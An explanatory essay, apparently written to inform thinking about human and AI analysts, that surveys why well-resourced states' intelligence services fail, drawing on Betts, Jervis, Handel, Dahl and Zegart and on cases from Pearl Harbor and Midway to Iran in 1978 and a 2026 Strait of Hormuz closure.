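# What the intelligence failures of well-resourced states show about capable analysts, human and AI

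## What intelligence analysts do and what counts as a failure

Intelligence analysts judge what foreign states and armed groups are doing, can do and intend to do, using incomplete information that the other side often wants to hide. Governments use these judgments to decide when to mobilise, negotiate, arm or do nothing. People call a judgment an intelligence failure when it is badly wrong about something important. The famous examples are the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973, the American belief in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. In each case, the government that was wrong had trained analysts and a large system for collecting secrets. Researchers have tried since the early 1960s to explain how such failures can happen despite these resources, and whether they are inevitable.

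### From collection to decision

Intelligence agencies usually describe their work as a cycle. *What is Intelligence?*, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which the American agencies work under, lists the steps as direction, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination. The cycle begins when someone in government asks a question. Collectors gather material from satellites, intercepted messages, human agents and open sources. Specialists translate it, decode it or describe what a photograph shows. Analysts then combine this material and, according to the CIA, judge what is happening, why, what might happen next and how it affects American interests. The result goes back to the policymaker who asked.

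Much of what intelligence analysts write is either an estimate or a warning. An estimate is a written judgment about something unknown, such as an opponent's intentions or weapons. A warning is a judgment that a hostile act may be coming, delivered to someone who can act on it. *Beyond the binary* (Ikani, 2025) follows a warning through three stages (the analysis, its passage up through the organisation, and its reception by leaders) and shows that it can fail at any of them.

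Suppose a state called Norland moves 60,000 troops to its border with a neighbour, Sudmark. Sudmark's satellites photograph tanks, fuel trucks and a field hospital. Its listening stations pick up talk of an annual exercise. An agent in Norland's defence ministry reports that the ministry has cancelled all officers' leave. Norland may be holding its exercise, bluffing to get its way in a trade dispute, or preparing to attack, and it would send tanks to the border in all three cases. Sudmark's analysts write that an exercise is the most likely explanation and that an attack is possible. When their defence minister reads this, Norland's president has not yet decided what to do. Calling up Sudmark's reserves takes six days, costs a great deal and might persuade Norland that Sudmark means to strike first. Israeli leaders weighed much the same concerns in 1973, as Ikani notes.

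Gregory Treverton, a scholar of intelligence, distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. The number of tanks is a puzzle because it has a definite answer, which a good enough photograph will supply. What the president will do next week is a mystery because it depends on a human choice that can change at the last moment. Riehle (2025), who was an American counterintelligence analyst for over thirty years, uses the distinction in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* to explain why services do well on missile ranges and much less well on political decisions. He adds that judgments about mysteries are also hard to evaluate afterwards.

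### Signals, noise and the ways to be wrong

A signal is evidence that points to the coming event, such as Norland's commanders issuing live ammunition. Noise is the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it, such as last year's exercise in the same valley, a colonel's boast or a rumour from a border market. Signals are easy to pick out after an attack, but beforehand analysts receive them mixed in with the noise.

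Norland can also tamper with the evidence. Denial means hiding true evidence, for instance by moving at night and keeping off the radio. Deception means planting false evidence, for instance by announcing a false end date for the exercise. The political scientist Robert Jervis studied two American intelligence failures for the US government. His book *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2010) describes intelligence as a game between hiders and finders in which the hiders usually have the easier job. He points out that analysts who know deception is possible put less trust in accurate information, even when no one is trying to deceive them.

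Other errors come from the analyst's own side. One is mirror imaging, the assumption that an opponent weighs losses and risks as the analyst would. An analyst in Sudmark may reason that there will be no war because it would ruin Norland's exports and no sane government would accept that. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's board of estimates, came close to admitting this error when he explained, in a remark that Jervis reprints, that his staff missed the Soviet decision to put missiles into Cuba because they could not believe Khrushchev could make such a mistake. Another error is politicisation, which means bending analysis towards what its readers want to hear. If Sudmark's minister has staked his career on a treaty with Norland, analysts may soften "possible" to "unlikely" by the third draft without anyone ordering them to.

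A miss is a real attack with no warning before it, and a false alarm is a warning with no attack after it. Misses can more or less be counted, but false alarms are harder to count because a warning may prevent the attack it predicts. Riehle recounts that when General Martin Herem took command of Estonia's defence forces in 2018, he reportedly told his intelligence chief, "Failure is written into your job description." Critics blame the intelligence staff if war comes without a warning. If the staff predict a war and the army mobilises but no war follows, critics blame them for the alarm, though the mobilisation may have deterred the enemy. The political scientist Richard Betts had already raised this problem in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), which cites the case of an attacker who cancels because he has lost surprise, so that a successful warning discredits the people who gave it.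 Some unknown share of recorded false alarms must be successes of this kind.

An intelligence failure, in the most direct sense, is a serious mismatch between what a state's intelligence system judged and what was true or later happened. A policy failure is a leader's failure to act well on an adequate intelligence judgment. Sudmark has an intelligence failure if its analysts report an exercise and the tanks then cross the border, but a policy failure if they warn that an attack is coming, probably within the week, and the minister does nothing.

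Not everyone accepts this line. Gentry (2008), in *Intelligence Failure Reframed*, defines intelligence failure at the level of the whole state, so that it covers failure to use intelligence as well as failure to produce it. Betts goes further and calls intelligence failure inseparable from policy failure, because analysts and leaders continually influence each other and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. This is probably right as a description of how governments work, but anyone who wants to know what better analysts would change has to keep the two apart, since a better estimate does little if a minister will not read it. Merging the categories is also suspect because it could let policymakers blame intelligence for their own failures. Thomas Fingar, a former senior American analyst whom Riehle quotes, said he had learned that "policy success and intelligence failure" are the only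 two outcomes Washington recognises.

### Rival tests of failure

Scholars have not settled on a definition of intelligence failure. Koshinsky (2021) reviewed more than 210 sources for a master's thesis, *Defining Intelligence Failure*, and extracted 33 definitions. Ikani finds that writers constantly call warnings successes or failures but seldom say by what criterion. Most verdicts rest on one of three tests: whether the event surprised the government, whether the judgment was inaccurate, or whether the judgment failed to influence policy. Applying these tests to the same case produces different verdicts more often than one might expect.

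A British review shows how far the tests of accuracy and surprise can diverge. In 1951 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes assessments for the British government, looked back at 36 of its own papers on communist intentions since 1947. Riehle reports that 25 "proved correct", eight were "not yet proved incorrect" and three were wrong, all three about China. That is a good record for accuracy, with an error rate of 8 per cent, or 11 per cent without the undecided eight. Yet over the same years the committee failed the test of surprise on two of the largest events of the period, completely missing the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and the North Korean invasion of the South in 1950. Neither appears among the three errors, because the review counted only judgments that the committee had written down.

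People disagree in the same way about the end of the Soviet Union. Critics count it among the CIA's worst failures because the agency did not foresee the collapse. Its analysts answer that they had reported the weakening economy, the growing unrest and the forces pulling the republics apart, and that nobody could have been expected to predict the date. Both can be right, because the critics are judging whether the collapse came as a surprise and the analysts are judging whether their reports were accurate.

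Judging estimates by their influence gives different results again. In October 1990 an American national estimate, *Yugoslavia Transformed*, predicted that the Yugoslav federal system would cease to exist within a year and that ethnic violence would follow. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence the next June. Few estimates have been so accurate, but this one had little effect on policy. Riehle cites Treverton and Renanah Miles, who give three reasons for this. Officials were focused on the Soviet Union, two of the most senior considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia and did not accept the conclusion, and the estimate offered them nothing to do. It stated outright that the United States and its allies could do little to keep the country together. Even "policy failure" is therefore a doubtful label, because if the estimate was right about this too, it is hard to say how officials could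 have acted on it.

Accuracy is hard to apply as a test, though it may seem the most objective one. The British reviewers admitted that they had sometimes drafted "somewhat equivocally" and so left themselves a wide margin. When David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored Canadian forecasts decades later, about a fifth were too vague to score with confidence. Abbot Smith, a senior CIA estimator, once tried to work out a simple success rate for the agency's estimates, and reported in 1969 that it had "proved to be impossible". American reviewers have partly given up on measuring accuracy. ODNI's graders score a sample of reports each year from 0 to 3 against standards of good method, but they leave out the one standard that covers whether the judgments were accurate, so a report can get top marks and still be wrong.

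Jervis distinguishes two kinds of intelligence failure: an estimate that doesn't match reality, and work that falls short of what one can expect of good intelligence. He warns against inferring the second from the first. Misleading evidence will sometimes lead a careful analyst to the wrong answer, and careless analysts will sometimes be right by luck. Ikani grades each of her three stages separately, from full success to complete failure. On her scale, the American warning before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was a full success, although the invasion went ahead. Anyone who counts a war that nobody prevented as a failure will disagree with her, even if they agree on the facts.

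### What the record might imply about capability

The United States, Britain and Israel have spent heavily on intelligence for decades and have strong reasons to want it to work. Jervis sees no reason to believe that failures have become less frequent. Betts, in a later book summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), wrote that "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures". One possible lesson is that greater capability may not prevent misjudgment, since states with money, staff and secrets still fail. A far more capable analyst might still mistake Norland's tanks for part of an exercise. The lesson would also apply to AI analysts, meaning AI systems that produce estimates or warnings for someone else to act on.

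The inference is loose as it stands. "Still fail" could mean failing one time in three or one time in three hundred, and Jervis concedes that studying only failures cannot test what causes them. "Capability" is ambiguous too, because it can mean having better evidence or reasoning better from the same evidence.

Rich states have better evidence than poor ones. In the late 1970s, as Jervis recalls, the United States was tapping Soviet undersea cables and receiving the Warsaw Pact's plans from a Polish colonel, Ryszard Kuklinski. Analysts could not have obtained that information by reasoning better. Better reasoning means making better use of the same evidence, and most of Jervis's complaints are about analysts' failure to do this. He says they do not frame hypotheses that evidence could refute, do not ask what they should be seeing if they are right, and overlook the significance of absent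 evidence. In Sudmark, an analyst without a copy of Norland's orders could still reason better by noticing that Norland has brought bridging equipment to the river for this exercise but did not for any of the last five.

Money probably buys collection more reliably than good analysis. So we can learn a fair amount from the failures of rich states about the limits of collection, but less about how a much better reasoner would have done with the same file. Jervis thinks that in his two cases, Iran before the 1979 revolution and Iraq before the 2003 war, better analysis would mainly have made the judgments less certain, without reversing them. In an intermediate case, a service has collected the decisive item but no analyst has read it. More reading, by people or machines, would help there without new sources or deeper reasoning.

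### Six causes of failure

How much either kind of capability would help depends on what went wrong. The explanations in the literature reduce fairly well to six.

1. Missing or ambiguous evidence. The decisive item is not in the file, or what is there fits several readings. The British reviewers of 1951 traced their errors on China partly to a lack of intercepted communications.
2. Deception. The opponent hides true evidence or plants false evidence, so this heading takes in denial as well.
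3. An opponent who has not yet decided. There is no secret to steal, because Norland's president does not know what she will do. Even after a decision, Jervis observes, intentions often exist in only a few heads and can change quickly.
4. Errors of inference. The evidence would support a better judgment than the one the analysts reach. Mirror imaging belongs here, and so does clinging to an assumption that the evidence has stopped supporting.
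5. Organisational barriers. One agency holds a clue that another needs and lacks the clearance to see, or a warning has to pass through several offices, any of which can stop or dilute it. Politicisation belongs here when it alters a judgment on its way up.
6. Leaders who do not listen. An adequate warning arrives in time, and the person who could act on it dismisses it, distrusts its source or will not pay the cost of responding.

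Real failures usually have more than one of these causes. Norland deceives Sudmark's analysts by announcing an end date, and the deception works because they already expect an exercise and have stopped testing that belief, which is an error of inference. A source in the president's office might save them from both, but only if the president has already decided what to do.

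## The view that intelligence failure is inevitable

Richard Betts made the classic case that governments cannot eliminate these causes through reform. He published *Analysis, War, and Decision* in 1978, shortly after US congressional investigators and Israeli reformers had drawn up long lists of organisational reforms. Betts expected most of them to disappoint because, he wrote, many sources of error are "unresolvable paradoxes and dilemmas rather than curable pathologies".

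### Ambiguity, ambivalence and atrophy

The argument begins with the ambiguity of the evidence. Norland's tanks are consistent with an exercise, a bluff or an attack, and gathering more evidence often just adds support for all three readings.

Ambiguous evidence leaves analysts ambivalent, because they can defend more than one reading and have no safe rule for choosing between them. Betts's article illustrates this best in a footnote about two crises. Before the October 1973 war, officials disregarded warning signs because they contradicted finished analysis, which played down the chance of war. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American officials made the opposite mistake by focusing on the latest raw reports and neglecting the finished analysis, and a Senate committee later criticised them for it. An agency that had learned the lesson of either case would have been more likely to make the mistake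 in the other.

After an intelligence failure, governments set up new offices and rules, but these atrophy because precautions are a daily burden, while the danger they guard against may not return for twenty years. Betts quotes the sociologist Harold Wilensky's view that in most organisations "time subverts intelligence", because authority, departmental rivalry and established doctrine eventually prevail. Even a new reform may change little. After the 1973 war, proposals in Israel included an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central evaluation unit. Betts notes that the United States had a counterpart to each, but American intelligence had also failed over that war.

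### Six remedies and what they cost

Betts considers six common remedies. He finds that each either is impractical, because leaders have so little time, or solves an old problem while creating a new one.

Under worst-case analysis, a government acts on the most threatening reading of the evidence. Sudmark would call up its reserves for every Norland exercise, at great expense, and might one day frighten Norland into the attack Sudmark feared. Sudmark would also lose credibility. Betts learned from Michael Handel, a scholar of surprise attack, that Israeli commanders had thought an attack more probable in May 1973 than they did in October. When none came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, complained that he could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers, and in October, when he was right, he could not persuade his colleagues.

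Under multiple advocacy, a leader hears rival views from the people who hold them. This works only if the rivals have roughly equal influence, information and bargaining skill, and Betts doubts that anyone can arrange that by design. If they are equal, bad arguments gain force along with good ones, and a leader who isn't an expert has to judge between experts. Hearing rival views also takes time, and Betts recalls that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff he could not read all the analyses relevant to his own work.

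A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, which helps when nobody believes the alternative. But everyone knows that disagreeing is the advocate's job, so they discount what he says, and leaders may feel reassured that they have heard the other side without having weighed it. Betts later came to support a similar role. According to Dujmovic's (2007) review of his book *Enemies of Intelligence*, Betts proposed that every major estimate include a case for sudden change, argued by a generalist with a reputation for "exceptional thinking". Dujmovic adds that the idea is not new, since Israel had already used such a system.

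Consolidation merges agencies, or puts their analysts in one centre, so that a clue in one office reaches the people who need it in another. It also leaves fewer independent teams to catch a shared mistake. In 2005, after the error over Iraq's weapons, an official commission proposed more such centres. Betts objected that they would weaken competition between analysts, create new barriers around information and become large bureaucracies.

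Sanctions and incentives distort analysts' warnings. Analysts whose bosses punish them for missing an attack will warn too often, or write too vaguely to be proved wrong. If their bosses punish false alarms instead, they will keep quiet. Protecting the head of intelligence from political pressure involves a similar tradeoff. The American Interest (2007) reports that Betts opposed a fixed term for the director of national intelligence, because presidents stop listening to directors with whom they lack rapport.

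Betts's sixth remedy, which he calls cognitive rehabilitation, would train people to notice and question their own assumptions, but he wrote in the later book that "cognition cannot be altered by legislation". Nobody can read a thousand reports without assumptions, and an analyst who doubts every assumption will not reach a judgment in time to warn of an attack. Leaders would also need the training, and they have the least time for it.

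### Leaders before analysts

In that book, Betts sorts the obstacles into three groups. Foreign adversaries are the "outside enemies" of intelligence. Poor organisation, missing skills and negligence are the "innocent enemies", and most debate about reform concerns these. The limits of human thought and the trade-offs built into the work are the "inherent enemies", which he calls extraordinarily resistant, though "not immune to defeat".

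Betts blames major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, and only secondarily on analysts who missed the relevant data. He still held this view in 2007: "Failures occur more often at the consuming than the producing end of intelligence."

The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2010) summarises Jervis's explanation of why leaders resist good analysis. He argues that presidents need confident judgments to sell a policy to the public and to sleep at night. Even good news can be unwelcome. Lyndon Johnson did not want to hear the CIA's judgment that other countries would not fall to communism if South Vietnam did, because he had built his Vietnam policy on the theory that they would.

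If Betts is right, the list of famous disasters is a poor guide to what analysts can do, because some happened despite adequate analysis. In those cases, a far more capable analyst would have changed little without also being more persuasive. Betts urges intelligence officers to deliver unwelcome news in a way that leaders cannot ignore, which he calls "grabbing the lapels". He refuses to separate intelligence failure from policy failure, so much of what he calls inevitable intelligence failure is policy failure as defined here. It is harder to say whether he is right that leaders cause most failures. That is a claim about frequency, and Jervis doubts that anyone could establish either the number of failures or the number of occasions on which intelligence might have failed.

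### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

A recent war tests Betts's point about leaders. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, and Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a closure cuts off a fifth of the world's energy supply.

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Trump in several briefings before the war that Iran might close the strait, according to people with knowledge of the discussions, whose account appeared in a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima carried in March. Caine said American officials had long believed Iran would use mines, drones and missiles to do it. Trump acknowledged the risk but told his team that Tehran would probably capitulate first, and that the American military could handle it if Iran tried.

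In August the Journal reported that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, had briefed Trump days before he approved the Iran war. NDTV's *Tulsi Gabbard 'Predicted' Iran War Course Even Before Trump Greenlit It* says she warned that Iran would "rush" to close the strait, while Ynet's version of the same report says Iran would "likely" do so. She also gave two warnings that came true: that killing Iran's supreme leader could bring a more hard-line government to power, and that Iran would strike American forces and partners across the region.

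These accounts rest on unnamed sources, and once a war goes badly, officials who gave warnings have good reason to tell reporters about them. Officials have said less on the record. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Gabbard and the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, told senators on 18 March that their agencies had regularly briefed the administration on how Iran would respond to an attack. Tucker, Klepper and Groves (2026) reported the same day that Gabbard would not say in public whether she had warned Trump himself about the strait.

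Others shared Trump's optimism. Cohen, Mattingly and colleagues (2026) report in *Trump administration underestimated Iran war's impact on Strait of Hormuz* that the Pentagon and the National Security Council significantly underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait. Officials reportedly admitted to lawmakers in private that they had not planned for a closure in response to the strikes. They had believed that closing the strait would hurt Iran more than the United States, and Iran's empty threats after American strikes the previous summer had strengthened that belief. The White House denies this and says it had prepared for any Iranian action. Outside experts had made a milder version of the same error. Iran specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations recall that planners always allowed for a closure, but say the prevailing view was that Iran would attempt one only as a last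 resort.

The pattern continued after the war began. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, judged that Iran could keep the strait shut for one to six months. A senior White House official said that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had not seen this assessment and that nobody had briefed Trump on it (Treene, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *US furiously seeks to avert potential monthslong closure of Strait of Hormuz*). The Pentagon's spokesman called a six-month closure "an impossibility and completely unacceptable" to Hegseth. Hegseth's refusal to accept a long closure was not evidence that Iran could not maintain one. According to NDTV, Iran's Revolutionary Guard still controlled commercial shipping through the strait six months into the war.

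If the reports are accurate, this fits Betts's pattern and was mainly a policy failure, because Trump received an adequate warning but trusted his own reading of Iran's intentions over it. More accurate analysts could have told him little more about whether Iran would close the strait. But the planners made an ordinary error of inference when they assumed what Iran would find too damaging to itself, and one war is not enough evidence that leaders are to blame in most cases.

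### When sound reasoning reaches the wrong answer

Jervis, who warns against inferring bad work from a wrong answer, is similarly pessimistic, but his argument starts from how analysts reason. They rely on generalisations about how governments behave, all of which have exceptions, and many intelligence failures concern those exceptions. Careful analysts will favour a wrong answer when it is more plausible than the truth. Jervis says this of parts of the case against Iraq in 2002, and Betts also called that year's estimate the proper one on the evidence then available.

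Jervis first developed this view while studying the CIA's failure on Iran. In November 1978, riots drove the Shah, Iran's monarch and a close American ally, to install a military government. Robert Bowie, who ran the CIA's analytic arm, the National Foreign Assessment Center (NFAC), had recently told Congress that the unrest seemed to be diminishing. Bowie asked Jervis to find out how his analysts had gone so wrong. Jervis and John Devlin, a senior analyst close to retirement, finished the CIA's *Analysis of NFAC's Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis, Mid-1977* (1979) in June 1979, after the Shah had fallen.

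The analysts had started out believing that the Shah was strong and his opponents weak and divided. A CIA weekly summary of November 1977 stated that he faced no serious domestic threat and that, at 58, he was in good health. In fact, French doctors were treating him for cancer and, as far as Jervis can tell, did not inform even their own government. Jervis suspects that the illness helps to explain why the Shah never used massive force. A crackdown would have made the generals more powerful, and the Shah expected to leave the throne soon to a son who could not control them.

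Analysts remained optimistic through 1978 because they expected the Shah to crack down if the unrest became dangerous, and they expected the opposition to split. According to a draft national estimate in September, the government had as much force as it needed, and the chance of riots getting out of control was relatively small. Neither expectation was foolish, since the army stayed loyal until very late in the year and most academics, journalists and foreign governments foresaw no more than the CIA did.

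Almost no evidence could count against either belief. When the Shah did not crack down, analysts concluded that the unrest could not yet be serious. When his opponents marched together, they might still split later. Only events that gravely threatened the regime could prove the analysts wrong, and by then a warning would be of little use. The two beliefs were also hard to reconcile. Repression would presumably unite the opposition, and the longer the Shah waited for it to split, the harder repression would become. The analysts also expected the Shah to use force while the American embassy was urging him to liberalise, a conflict they had not noticed until Jervis asked them about it. The CIA did not let them comment on American policy, and they had stopped thinking about it.

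Much of this was fixable, and Jervis and Devlin's CIA study describes how. Analysts should have set out rival explanations, with the evidence for and against each. They should have made explicit predictions, because when disturbing news arrives bit by bit, people fail to notice that events they would have called unthinkable a year earlier are now happening. They could have told their readers that evidence against the belief in a crackdown would arrive only once the situation was desperate, and that this limited how much confidence the belief deserved. NFAC produced no paper mainly about whether the opposition could overthrow the regime.

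Even so, Jervis and Devlin think better work would have gained only a little time. Given what the analysts believed at the outset, they were unlikely to grasp the danger much before sometime in September, though better methods would have made them more likely to grasp it before November. Jervis doubts that Washington could have used the extra time, perhaps two months, well, since the government was deeply divided over Iran and the forces behind the revolution were largely beyond American influence. Simply promoting the people who saw the danger earlier would not have helped either. Most of them had thought the Shah weak for years, and Jervis and Devlin suspect they had wrongly predicted his fall several times before.

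Iran may make the pessimists' case look somewhat stronger than it is, because revolutions are unusually hard to foresee. What each group of Iranians did depended on what it expected the others to do, and spies could not have stolen that information from anyone. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, misjudged parts of it. When Congress complained that American intelligence had missed the 1974 coup in Portugal, Henry Kissinger replied, "Why the hell should we know better than the government that's being overthrown?" A surprise attack is different because at least the attacker knows it is coming.

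### Handel's paradox

An attacker who wants surprise, as the Iranian opposition did not, can exploit the defender's sense of what is plausible. Handel saw a paradox in this. The riskier an operation looks, the less the defender expects it and prepares for it, which makes it less risky.

Suppose Norland could attack through a mountain pass in winter. The attack has a 10 per cent chance of success if Sudmark guards the pass and an 80 per cent chance if it does not. Sudmark's analysts assume the pass is guarded and sensibly report that Norland would have to be reckless to attack there. Sudmark's generals then move the brigade in the pass down to the plain, where an attack looks more likely. An attack through the pass now has an 80 per cent chance of success, partly because of the analysts' report. Sherman Kent's remark about Khrushchev and the Cuban missiles is close to this reasoning.

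Knowing about the paradox does not free Sudmark from it. Norland could do dozens of reckless things and will probably do none of them, so Sudmark would raise many false alarms if it always expected the reckless option. But the paradox applies only where the danger to the attacker depends on the defender being ready. A plan that would fail even against an unprepared defender is as bad as it looks. Surprise at the start does not guarantee success either. Khrushchev had to withdraw his missiles from Cuba after American reconnaissance found them.

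### What "inevitable" can mean

People who call intelligence failure inevitable may mean that every state will eventually suffer some failure. They may mean that no reform lowers the rate of failure. Or they may mean that nobody could have avoided a particular failure, such as the one over Iran. The arguments of Betts, Jervis and Handel do not support these three claims equally.

These arguments are good support for the claim that failure is inevitable in the long run. Evidence will sometimes mislead a careful reader, and an opponent who can choose his plan will tend to choose one that the defender has ruled out. But the claim is weaker than it sounds, because failure can be close to inevitable even for a service that is five times better than another. If a service has a 5 per cent chance of a serious misjudgment in each crisis, and the crises are independent, its chance of at least one failure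 over fifty crises is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. For a service with a 1 per cent risk per crisis, the chance is about 39 per cent over fifty crises, but it also reaches 92 per cent after 250.

The claim that no reform lowers the rate of failure has little support. Betts does not make it, and Dujmovic reads him as expecting better analytic procedures to bring marginal improvement. The dilemmas show only that each remedy has a drawback. Reform would be useless if the drawback always cancelled the gain. It may do so when a service simply becomes quicker to warn, since it then has fewer misses but more false alarms. But a new source inside Norland's defence ministry, or a better reading of the old ones, could reduce both. Jervis thinks that more disciplined reasoning raises the chances of being right, and his impression is that the CIA's analysts were more competent by 2002 than in 1978.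 Without a count of failures, though, that impression is only weak evidence that the rate fell.

Jervis leaves open whether particular failures were avoidable: "even if particular instances could have been avoided, the general phenomenon cannot." His own study of Iran concludes that better methods might have produced a warning some weeks earlier, but probably not a year earlier. Judging any other case requires asking what was in the file, who had read it, and what a competent person could have concluded from it at the time. Critics of the inevitability view have examined the famous cases this way, and they think most of those failures were avoidable.

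## The view that each failure was avoidable

People who think a failure was avoidable often argue from a similar case in which intelligence worked, usually the Battle of Midway. Six months after the Japanese surprised the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, they tried to surprise it again at Midway, an island base northwest of Hawaii, and found three American aircraft carriers waiting. In *The Battle of Midway*, Wirtz (2025) names Ariel Levite's *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) and a later book by Erik Dahl as the leading works on intelligence success, and both start from this battle. The comparison is tempting because the Americans faced the same enemy in the same ocean, and Wirtz points out that the intelligence officers who got Midway right had also contributed to the failure at Pearl Harbor.

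### How the Americans foresaw Midway

Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of Japan's Combined Fleet, wanted to attack Midway mainly to draw out the American carriers and destroy them. The plan required over 200 ships, including 8 carriers, for Midway and a diversion towards Alaska, according to *A Priceless Advantage* (1993), a history from the NSA, the American codebreaking agency. Unlike Norland's president, Yamamoto had made up his mind, and he needed radio to assemble and control a force of that size.

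American traffic analysts studied the outward features of this radio traffic, such as which stations were transmitting and how often, while codebreakers tried to read the messages. Station Hypo, the navy's codebreaking unit at Pearl Harbor under Joseph Rochefort, redoubled its work on the main Japanese naval code, JN-25, after the attack in December. By the spring of 1942 it could still read only a small part of what it intercepted, but that was enough to show that a large operation was coming in the central Pacific.

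The Japanese called the target "AF" in the decoded messages. American analysts in the Philippines had matched AF to Midway on 13 March. Their colleagues in Hawaii and Melbourne came to agree, partly because the Japanese used codes beginning with A for American places. In mid-May, though, some officers in Washington thought AF was Samoa, the West Coast or Hawaii.

Jasper Holmes, an analyst at Hypo, thought of a way to test whether AF meant Midway. He knew how Midway got its fresh water and that an undersea cable still connected the island to Hawaii. The navy used this cable, which the Japanese could not overhear, to tell Midway's garrison to report by radio, in plain English, that its water plant had broken down. On 22 May the Melbourne station published its translation of a Japanese intelligence report that the AF air unit had only enough water for two weeks. Parker says in *Revisiting the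 Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway* that this ended the controversy. He had earlier written that no direct evidence of the ruse existed, because he could not find the order in the Pacific Fleet's files. Donald Showers, a retired admiral, then wrote to Parker that he had been sitting at the next desk when Holmes proposed it.

Betts argues that more evidence often adds support for every reading. But Holmes had found a way to make the Japanese produce evidence that fitted only one. They would hardly have sent the water report if AF meant Samoa.

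On 27 May Edwin Layton, the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, told its commander, Admiral Chester Nimitz, that air strikes on Midway would probably come on the morning of 4 June, from the northwest on a bearing of 325 degrees. The Japanese attacked that morning. Nimitz had ordered emergency repairs to a damaged carrier, the Yorktown, and sent it with two others to wait near Midway.

He did this despite considerable doubt. The army command on Oahu expected another attack on Pearl Harbor, the War Department worried about the West Coast, and some officers suspected that the Japanese were planting the messages. One Japanese unit had given Midway as its postal address, which George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, thought "a little bit too thick". Nimitz and his staff asked the intelligence officers how they had reached their conclusions before relying on them. Safford (2020), in *The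 Inside Story of the Battle of Midway*, quotes an argument comparing the two possible errors: if the fleet prepared and no attack came, it would look silly but could refuel and return to station, whereas if it did not prepare, the result might be a second Pearl Harbor.

Midway therefore counts against the claim that intelligence failure is always inevitable. The Japanese hid their plans and staged a diversion but still failed to surprise the Americans, who had improved a great deal in the six months since Pearl Harbor.

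It is less clear how often anyone could repeat this. Wirtz calls predictions as specific as Layton's rare, and notes that Layton had the advantage that the Japanese fleet was already at sea. The Americans were also at war by then, so nobody had to persuade Nimitz that Japan might attack. The victory is weaker evidence than the forecast. In *Was the Battle of Midway Won or Lost?*, Wirtz (2026) points out that the Japanese brought four carriers when they could have brought more, and that the first six American air strikes scored only one hit, on an oil tanker.

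### Missing information and unreceptive leaders

Roberta Wohlstetter argued in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) that the Americans had signals of the Japanese attack but could not pick them out from the noise. Her book established the language of signals and noise. Levite compared Pearl Harbor with Midway and disagreed. He argued that the Americans had too little good information in December 1941 and drew the right conclusion once they had it in May 1942. If he is right, some surprises that look like failures of analysis are failures of collection, and the remedy is better sources.

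Dahl (2013), in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, reaches a similar conclusion from more cases. Besides Pearl Harbor and Midway, he examines nine surprise attacks from the Korean War to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. He also compares the 1998 bombings of American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and the attacks of 11 September 2001 with a 1993 plot against New York that the authorities stopped. According to his theory of preventive action, a government stops an attack when it has precise warning and its leaders are willing to act on that warning. General knowledge that an enemy is hostile, which American officials had before the embassy bombings, is seldom enough. In 1993 they had specific intelligence about the plot, and the bombing of the World Trade Center earlier that year had convinced them that the threat was real.

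Dahl's theory explains Midway, where both conditions held, and why some leaders ignore vaguer warnings. As Wirtz observes, a commander knows the burdens a response will impose, while the damage from an attack is only a possibility.

The theory is hard to test. According to Burkett (2017), in *Constructing Cassandra*, Dahl blames the intelligence agencies when leaders reject a warning, because the warning must have lacked clarity or specificity. By that reasoning, no rejected warning could show that a specific warning is not enough. A fair test would grade each warning's precision without looking at how leaders responded. Layton's forecast would easily count as precise, but Dahl describes many of his other cases too briefly to grade. A review from Air University Press, *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, calls his treatment of the nine attacks cursory. It adds that he considers only why the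 Americans were surprised in 1973, and does not explain what Washington could have done about the 1968 Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia if it had foreseen it.

Dahl's theory leaves open why a rich state would lack the information it needs, or have it and not use it. Amy Zegart's *Spying Blind* (2007) gives an answer for 11 September. She traced the CIA's and FBI's counterterrorism work from 1991 to 2001 and studied more than 300 intelligence reform recommendations from that decade, most of which the government never carried out. She identified 23 occasions when the two agencies might have disrupted the plot. She puts more blame on organisations built for the Cold War, which failed to adapt to terrorism, than on careless individuals.

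The recommendations are better evidence that the failure was avoidable than the missed opportunities are, because the reformers of the 1990s described the defects before the attack, whereas anyone who knows how a plot ended can find moments when someone might have stopped it. Zegart also explains why the reformers failed. The agencies resisted, politicians had little to gain from intelligence reform, and power in Washington was too divided to force it through. So the faults were correctable in principle, but her account of why nobody corrected them is close to Betts's pessimism.

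### The wrong person in a key position

Wohlstetter described the officials who missed Pearl Harbor as "honest, dedicated, and intelligent men". Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli intelligence scholar, and Rose McDermott, an American political scientist, think that some other disasters happened because a few powerful people did not fit this description. Their book *Intelligence Success and Failure* (2017) compares three pairs of cases, each pair from a single war, so the country and many of its institutions are roughly the same within a pair. For each case, they examine the stakes, the organisational culture and the personalities.

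In the Soviet pair, Stalin rejected warnings before the German invasion in June 1941, but that autumn he trusted intelligence that Japan would not attack Siberia, which let him move troops west to defend Moscow. In the Israeli pair, Israel was surprised on 6 October 1973 but had a success six days later, when Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, warned the prime minister's inner cabinet that Egypt was preparing a new offensive. Israel dropped its plans to seek a ceasefire and repelled the offensive.

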